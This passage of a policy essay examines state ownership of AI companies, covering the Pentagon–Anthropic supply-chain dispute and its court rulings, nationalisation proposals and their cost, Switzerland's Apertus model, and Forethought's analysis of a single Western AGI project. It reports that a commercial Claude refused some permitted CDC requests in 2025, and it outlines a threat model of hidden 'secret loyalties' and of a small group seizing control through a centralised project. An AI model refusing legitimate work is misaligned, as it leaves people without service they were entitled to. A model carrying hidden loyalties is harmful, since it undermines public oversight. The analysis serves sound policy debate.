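About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March, but the next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

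### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond.

The law Lin considered defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government retreated from the claim. Lin also pointed out that officials later discussed working with Anthropic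 on its powerful Mythos model. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might stop working during an operation. At the hearing in May he had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

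Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Such refusals are a reason to test a model thoroughly or buy a different one. They do much less to justify Hegseth's original order against Anthropic's unrelated business with military contractors, which Lin struck down.

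On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

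The Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, but Lin's order protected the company's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with contractors. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars, though its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may now be more careful about making disputes public.

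### Would shares have changed the dispute?

A 5% stake in Anthropic would have made attacking the company slightly more expensive for the government. The stake would have been worth $19 billion at February's valuation of $380 billion, so a boycott that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the Treasury $1.9 billion, more than nine times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. But Hegseth did not manage the Treasury's money, and an administration that wanted to make an example of Anthropic might have accepted the loss. The shares would not have given the Pentagon the right to change Claude's terms of use.

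With a golden share like the one in US Steel, the government could have blocked a merger or a foreign data centre until Anthropic dropped its limits. A court could stop this more easily if the share's terms restricted the reasons for a veto, as Belgium's did.

If the government had held half the votes in every class of Anthropic's shares, it might not have needed a public ultimatum. It could have pressed its case through directors it had helped to choose, who might have approved new contract terms in private and decided against suing. Lin could rule only because Anthropic's board chose to sue, and the lawsuit made public the Pentagon's emails and its thin justification. Other shareholders could have sued a controlling state for misusing its position, but they would first have had to find out what had happened.

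State control might weaken a company's right to free speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Congress did not create Anthropic, so the ruling may not apply. But the more directors a state chose, the harder it would be for the company to argue that the state was silencing a private critic.

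### Enforcing the mission or redirecting it

A public shareholder could be good at enforcing a company's mission. A government can afford a long lawsuit and employs experts who can test AI models. Unlike most investors with enough shares to sue, it does not have to judge success by the share price. Owning shares in Anthropic would also give a public body some of the leverage that state attorneys general already have over OpenAI.

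The Pentagon's defenders think the greater danger is a company that puts its own mission above the decisions of elected leaders. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern about concentrated power is serious, because if every leading developer imposed the same limit, a few executives could in effect set military policy. But in February 2026 Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Anthropic was offering to leave.

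The dispute also shows that a government may want much more from an AI company than safety. The Pentagon wanted a powerful model without limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it treated the company's explanation of its mission as disloyalty. In its registration statement, Anthropic warned investors of further "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If the same administration had controlled half of Anthropic's votes, it would have had less need to threaten the company from outside.

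The effect of a state shareholding depends heavily on which officials control it. An attorney general who sues over a reckless release acts for the state, and so does a defence secretary who demands fewer safeguards. Congress could give non-voting shares to a public body with the power to inspect board papers, sue over breaches of the mission and publish its findings. The body would not be allowed to choose directors or negotiate government contracts. It could help enforce the mission and would have little power to redirect it, as long as the president could not dismiss its leaders for bringing an unwelcome case.

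## Would AI built or fully owned by the state serve the public better?

A government that fully owned an AI developer could put safety and wide access ahead of profit, because it would have no other shareholders to satisfy. But the best-documented public model, Switzerland's Apertus, is useful but far less capable than the leading models. A single national project would also put the most capable AI under one government's control.

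### Four designs

A government could take over existing companies, pay a contractor to run a state laboratory, set up a public developer to work alongside private ones, or join other governments in a shared project.

| Design | Who sets the goals | Who pays | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised companies | The government, through managers it appoints | Taxpayers buy the companies; customers may cover running costs | Whoever the government allows |
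| State laboratory run by a contractor | A government department; the contractor hires and manages | Taxpayers, through yearly budgets | The government first, then approved researchers and companies |
| Public developer alongside private ones | Its public funders and its own scientists | Taxpayers, often with partners | Anyone, if it publishes its models |
| Joint international project | Member governments, under a treaty | Members, perhaps in proportion to national income | Members, and others if the treaty provides for them |

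If the US government nationalised only OpenAI, the company would still be competing with Anthropic, Google and others. To end the commercial race, the government would have to take over those rivals too or ban them from training frontier models.

### A plan to catch the companies if they fall

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the US government should take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. They say frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. The leading models are also similar, which keeps prices down, and rivals give away models only a few months behind. The companies could therefore fail as investments even though millions of people find their products useful.

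Schneier and Sanders would then split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side, which runs the models for users, would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict price rules. They expect public agencies to publish their models, refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and stop duplicating one another's training runs. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and staff would earn salaries in line with the civil service.

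Markets had not rejected either company by early December 2026, though investors had shown less interest in OpenAI than it had hoped.

If free models are nearly as good as the best ones, as the plan assumes, the government could run the free ones on public computers and leave the failed companies to their creditors. It would need to buy OpenAI or Anthropic only to get the next generation of models, and developing those depends on staff who could resign.

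Others would not wait for a crash to nationalise AI companies. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict mass job losses from their own products can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. The journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. That argument applies just as strongly while the companies are thriving, when buying them would cost the most.

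### What the government would have to pay

The US Constitution requires the government to compensate the owners of property it nationalises, and courts normally set that compensation at market value. The president also could not nationalise property alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

Buying Anthropic at its November valuation and OpenAI at its March valuation would cost about $2.35 trillion, or $6,900 per American. That is almost twelve times the $200 billion in research and development that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $94 billion a year in interest.

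The government would own valuable companies in return for its money, but the price would reflect the future profits investors expect. A government that planned to cut prices, publish the models or delay risky releases would be paying in full for profits it did not intend to collect.

A crash would make the purchase cheaper, as Schneier and Sanders assume, but the state would still have to pay. In 1976 Congress transferred the lines of several bankrupt railways, including Penn Central, to Conrail, a new government-backed company. Penn Central's estate fought over the price for years and settled for about $2.1 billion.

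If the government nationalised OpenAI, it would have to pay the company's foundation for its stake. The foundation could then spend that money on people anywhere in the world, but it would no longer control the company whose mission it was supposed to protect.

Running the companies would be expensive too. Anthropic alone owes contract payments over the twelve months after September 2026 equal to more than a third of the research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite. Customers could cover much of the running costs, as they do now, unless the new owner made the models free.

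### Pay, speed and the example of Los Alamos

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year. An AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares could earn far more at any private developer still in business. Schneier and Sanders reply that people who dislike public salaries can leave, if the remaining companies can afford to pay more. That reply is reasonable if the whole industry has collapsed, but if only one or two companies have failed, their rivals could hire the best researchers within weeks.

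Most US national laboratories are not bound by civil-service pay scales, because contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories and employ the staff. The government owns the sites and decides what work they do. This arrangement dates from the wartime project to build an atomic bomb, when the Army paid for the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and the University of California ran it under contract. Los Alamos opened in April 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later, so a state project can be very fast.

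When the Army began its atomic bomb project, it had no thriving industry to buy out, because hardly anyone in the West was spending money on a bomb. A reader commenting on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* made this point in reply to others who cited the project as evidence that centralisation need not slow research. The same reader thought that fusion research had slowed to a crawl once it was centralised, though another reader blamed the slow progress on the materials available in the 1960s.

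The bomb project also shows how little control the public may have over a public laboratory. Most members of Congress did not know what they were funding, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking him to set limits on using the bomb, but it probably never reached him.

Contractors can neglect safety in a state laboratory too. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground store and closed it for almost three years. Workers had mixed the waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with it. A private consortium was running the laboratory. The energy department cut the consortium's fee for the year by about 90% and later put the contract out to bid. The government could punish the contractor easily enough, but only after the accident.

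### What public developers have built

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two original versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using up to 4,096 specialised chips. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

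In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe publishing their model's weights, code, intermediate versions and the scripts for rebuilding its training data. They excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even text collected before the owners opted out. The data covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Few private developers have a commercial reason to do most of this.

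Apertus cost a modest amount to build. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity estimated the cost at ten million Swiss francs, though that is not an official budget. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company that helped pay for the work, reported that CSCS had contributed more than 10 million hours of chip time, which also supported other models. If renting the chips cost $2 to $3 an hour, 10 million hours would be worth $20 million to $30 million, an amount that Anthropic's contract payments reach in under four hours.

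Apertus performs about as well as that budget suggests. A specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that uses the model, estimated that it was two years behind the best US models when it came out, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). In the developers' own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored well below downloadable models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap and added image and audio understanding. But Liip, a Zurich digital agency, still had not used Apertus in work for clients, partly because the model's answers strayed from the documents they were meant to rely on.

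The model's makers do not consider this a failure. Imanol Schlag, a project leader, said in a CSCS announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 known outside deployments. Singapore's public AI programme built a version for South-East Asian languages, partly because it could see exactly what data had gone into the model.

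American public programmes have focused more on computers than on models. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives academics computing time, some of it donated by companies. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, which is less than Anthropic's contracts cost in two weeks. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by January 2027, but the law did not fund the computers.

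Budgets of this size can pay for research, specialised models and independent checks on companies' claims, but not for a frontier developer. A public developer could save money by adapting free models that others have trained, but it would then depend on companies continuing to release them.

### Do state-owned companies perform worse?

Private companies usually outperform state-owned ones on profit and productivity. The classic review is *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001). In one of the better studies it covers, which compared 23 airlines, full private ownership raised productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year. Another study rated the efficiency of Indian companies at 0.975 out of 1 for private ones and about 0.65 for state-owned ones. *From State to Market* also combines three studies of privatised companies, whose average profit rose from 8.6% of sales before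 privatisation to 12.6% after. Privatisation may not explain all of that rise, because governments may have sold their healthiest companies first and often opened markets to competition at the same time.

Arctic exploration may be the review's closest parallel to frontier research. Of 92 Arctic expeditions between 1818 and 1909, governments funded 35 and private backers funded 57. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, and the public ones lost more ships and lives.

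The US government has also owned companies that did no worse than private ones. During the Second World War it seized German and Japanese shares in 17 American companies, and it kept some of them for up to 23 years. Researchers found no significant difference in performance, though they could match only five of the companies with private competitors. The government acted as a passive investor, and the companies faced competition. The finding is therefore more encouraging for a public fund that only wants returns than for a government that nationalises an AI company to change what it does.

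Newer research puts more weight on how well a country is governed. The IMF's *State-Owned Enterprises in the Time of COVID-19* (2020) drew on about a million companies in 109 countries and found state-owned ones a third less productive on average. But state-owned companies in countries with less perceived corruption were more than three times as productive as those in countries with severe perceived corruption. *Governance and State-Owned Enterprises* (Baum, Hackney and colleagues, 2019) found that in countries with low corruption, state-owned companies in core sectors did as well as private ones.

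The model in *The Financial Premium and Real Cost of Bureaucrats in Businesses* suggests that removing all state-owned companies could cut a country's overall productivity by up to 40%, because some are technically better than their private rivals. In the same model, closing only the poor performers would raise productivity by up to 15%. A government deciding whether to own an AI developer should therefore give more weight to how well it runs the companies it already has than to the worldwide average for state-owned companies.

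Profit is also a poor measure of public benefit. When Britain restructured and privatised its electricity generation in 1990, costs fell by 5% a year, but one study found that producers and shareholders captured more than the whole gain while consumers and the government lost. Mexican companies became much more profitable after privatisation, but about 31% of the improvement came at the expense of workers who lost their jobs and 5% came from higher prices. The remaining 64% came from higher productivity. Megginson and Netter acknowledge finding little evidence on how privatisation affects consumers.

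A public AI developer's profit or loss does not show how well it serves the public. If it gave hospitals a good diagnostic model, it would report a loss, while a company that sold them the same model might report a large profit. Patients could still be better off with the public developer. But a public developer can also lose money through waste, so evaluators need other measures, such as how many people use its models, what they would otherwise have paid, and how often the models cause harm.

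### Should there be only one project?

Some proposals would merge all frontier AI development in the United States and allied countries into one project. The most careful comparison of this idea with the alternatives is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A single American project would have no Western competitor to beat, so its managers could spend longer on safety, though Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition can improve safety when rivals inspect one another's models. China might respond to a merged American effort by speeding up its own or by trying harder to steal the model's weights. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause development.

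The project would also hold far more power than any single company. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. It could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. Insiders might find it easier to give an AI system "secret loyalties", meaning hidden biases in favour of a small group. The project would work closely with a president who already commands the armed forces. In the worst case, a few people could use the technology to take permanent control.

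The project could limit these dangers by doing only the basic training and safety tests, then sharing nearly up-to-date models with companies to adapt and sell. But a government could end these arrangements, whereas independent competitors would not depend on its goodwill. Forethought judged that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but stressed that nobody should be confident either way.

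A reader commenting on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argued that more projects mean more chances of disaster, and that one catastrophic AI may do more damage than several good ones can repair. If each project carried an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be almost 10% with two projects and about 26% with six. The reader made a similar argument about theft. A spy with a 50% chance of stealing from a single project might have only a 33% chance against each of three, but a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

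One defender of the original analysis answered that a single careful developer might also rescue the rest, either by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it or by producing convincing evidence of danger. The critic doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable knowledge. Several months later, the defender was more worried about races and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

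The urn argument is a good reason to limit the number of dangerous training runs, but a government could do that without owning any developers, by requiring each to get permission before training a much more powerful model. The critic regarded such strict control as effectively centralisation. It still differs in an important way, because companies that need permission can keep separate staff, models and lawyers, and can take the government to court, as Anthropic did. The 5% risks are also unlikely to be independent, since developers use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. If they do, going from six projects to one would reduce the danger by less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

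### What would a national owner owe people abroad?

If the United States nationalised a company, it would have to compensate foreign shareholders. Under the same rule, it would owe foreign users nothing, even if they relied on the company's models for medical or legal advice.

A national AI project that shut out its allies could push them to start projects of their own, which would lose part of the safety benefit of having only one. There is a precedent in nuclear weapons. British scientists helped to build the bomb at Los Alamos under a wartime agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

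Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case for sharing AI's benefits worldwide would apply to a state owner at least as much as to a company. The state could share some of the benefits by selling access abroad on the same terms as at home, or by paying to adapt its models to languages that companies neglect. Apertus is shared more fully, because anyone in any country can download and change it. But its makers can release it so openly partly because it is not powerful enough to be very dangerous. A government with a frontier model would have good reason to keep the weights secret.

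A joint project would give other countries a say as well as access. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is one precedent, though its research has little military value. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively judges a joint AI project feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The United States would have to give up some control over a technology it leads in, and countries outside the treaty would still depend on what members chose to share.
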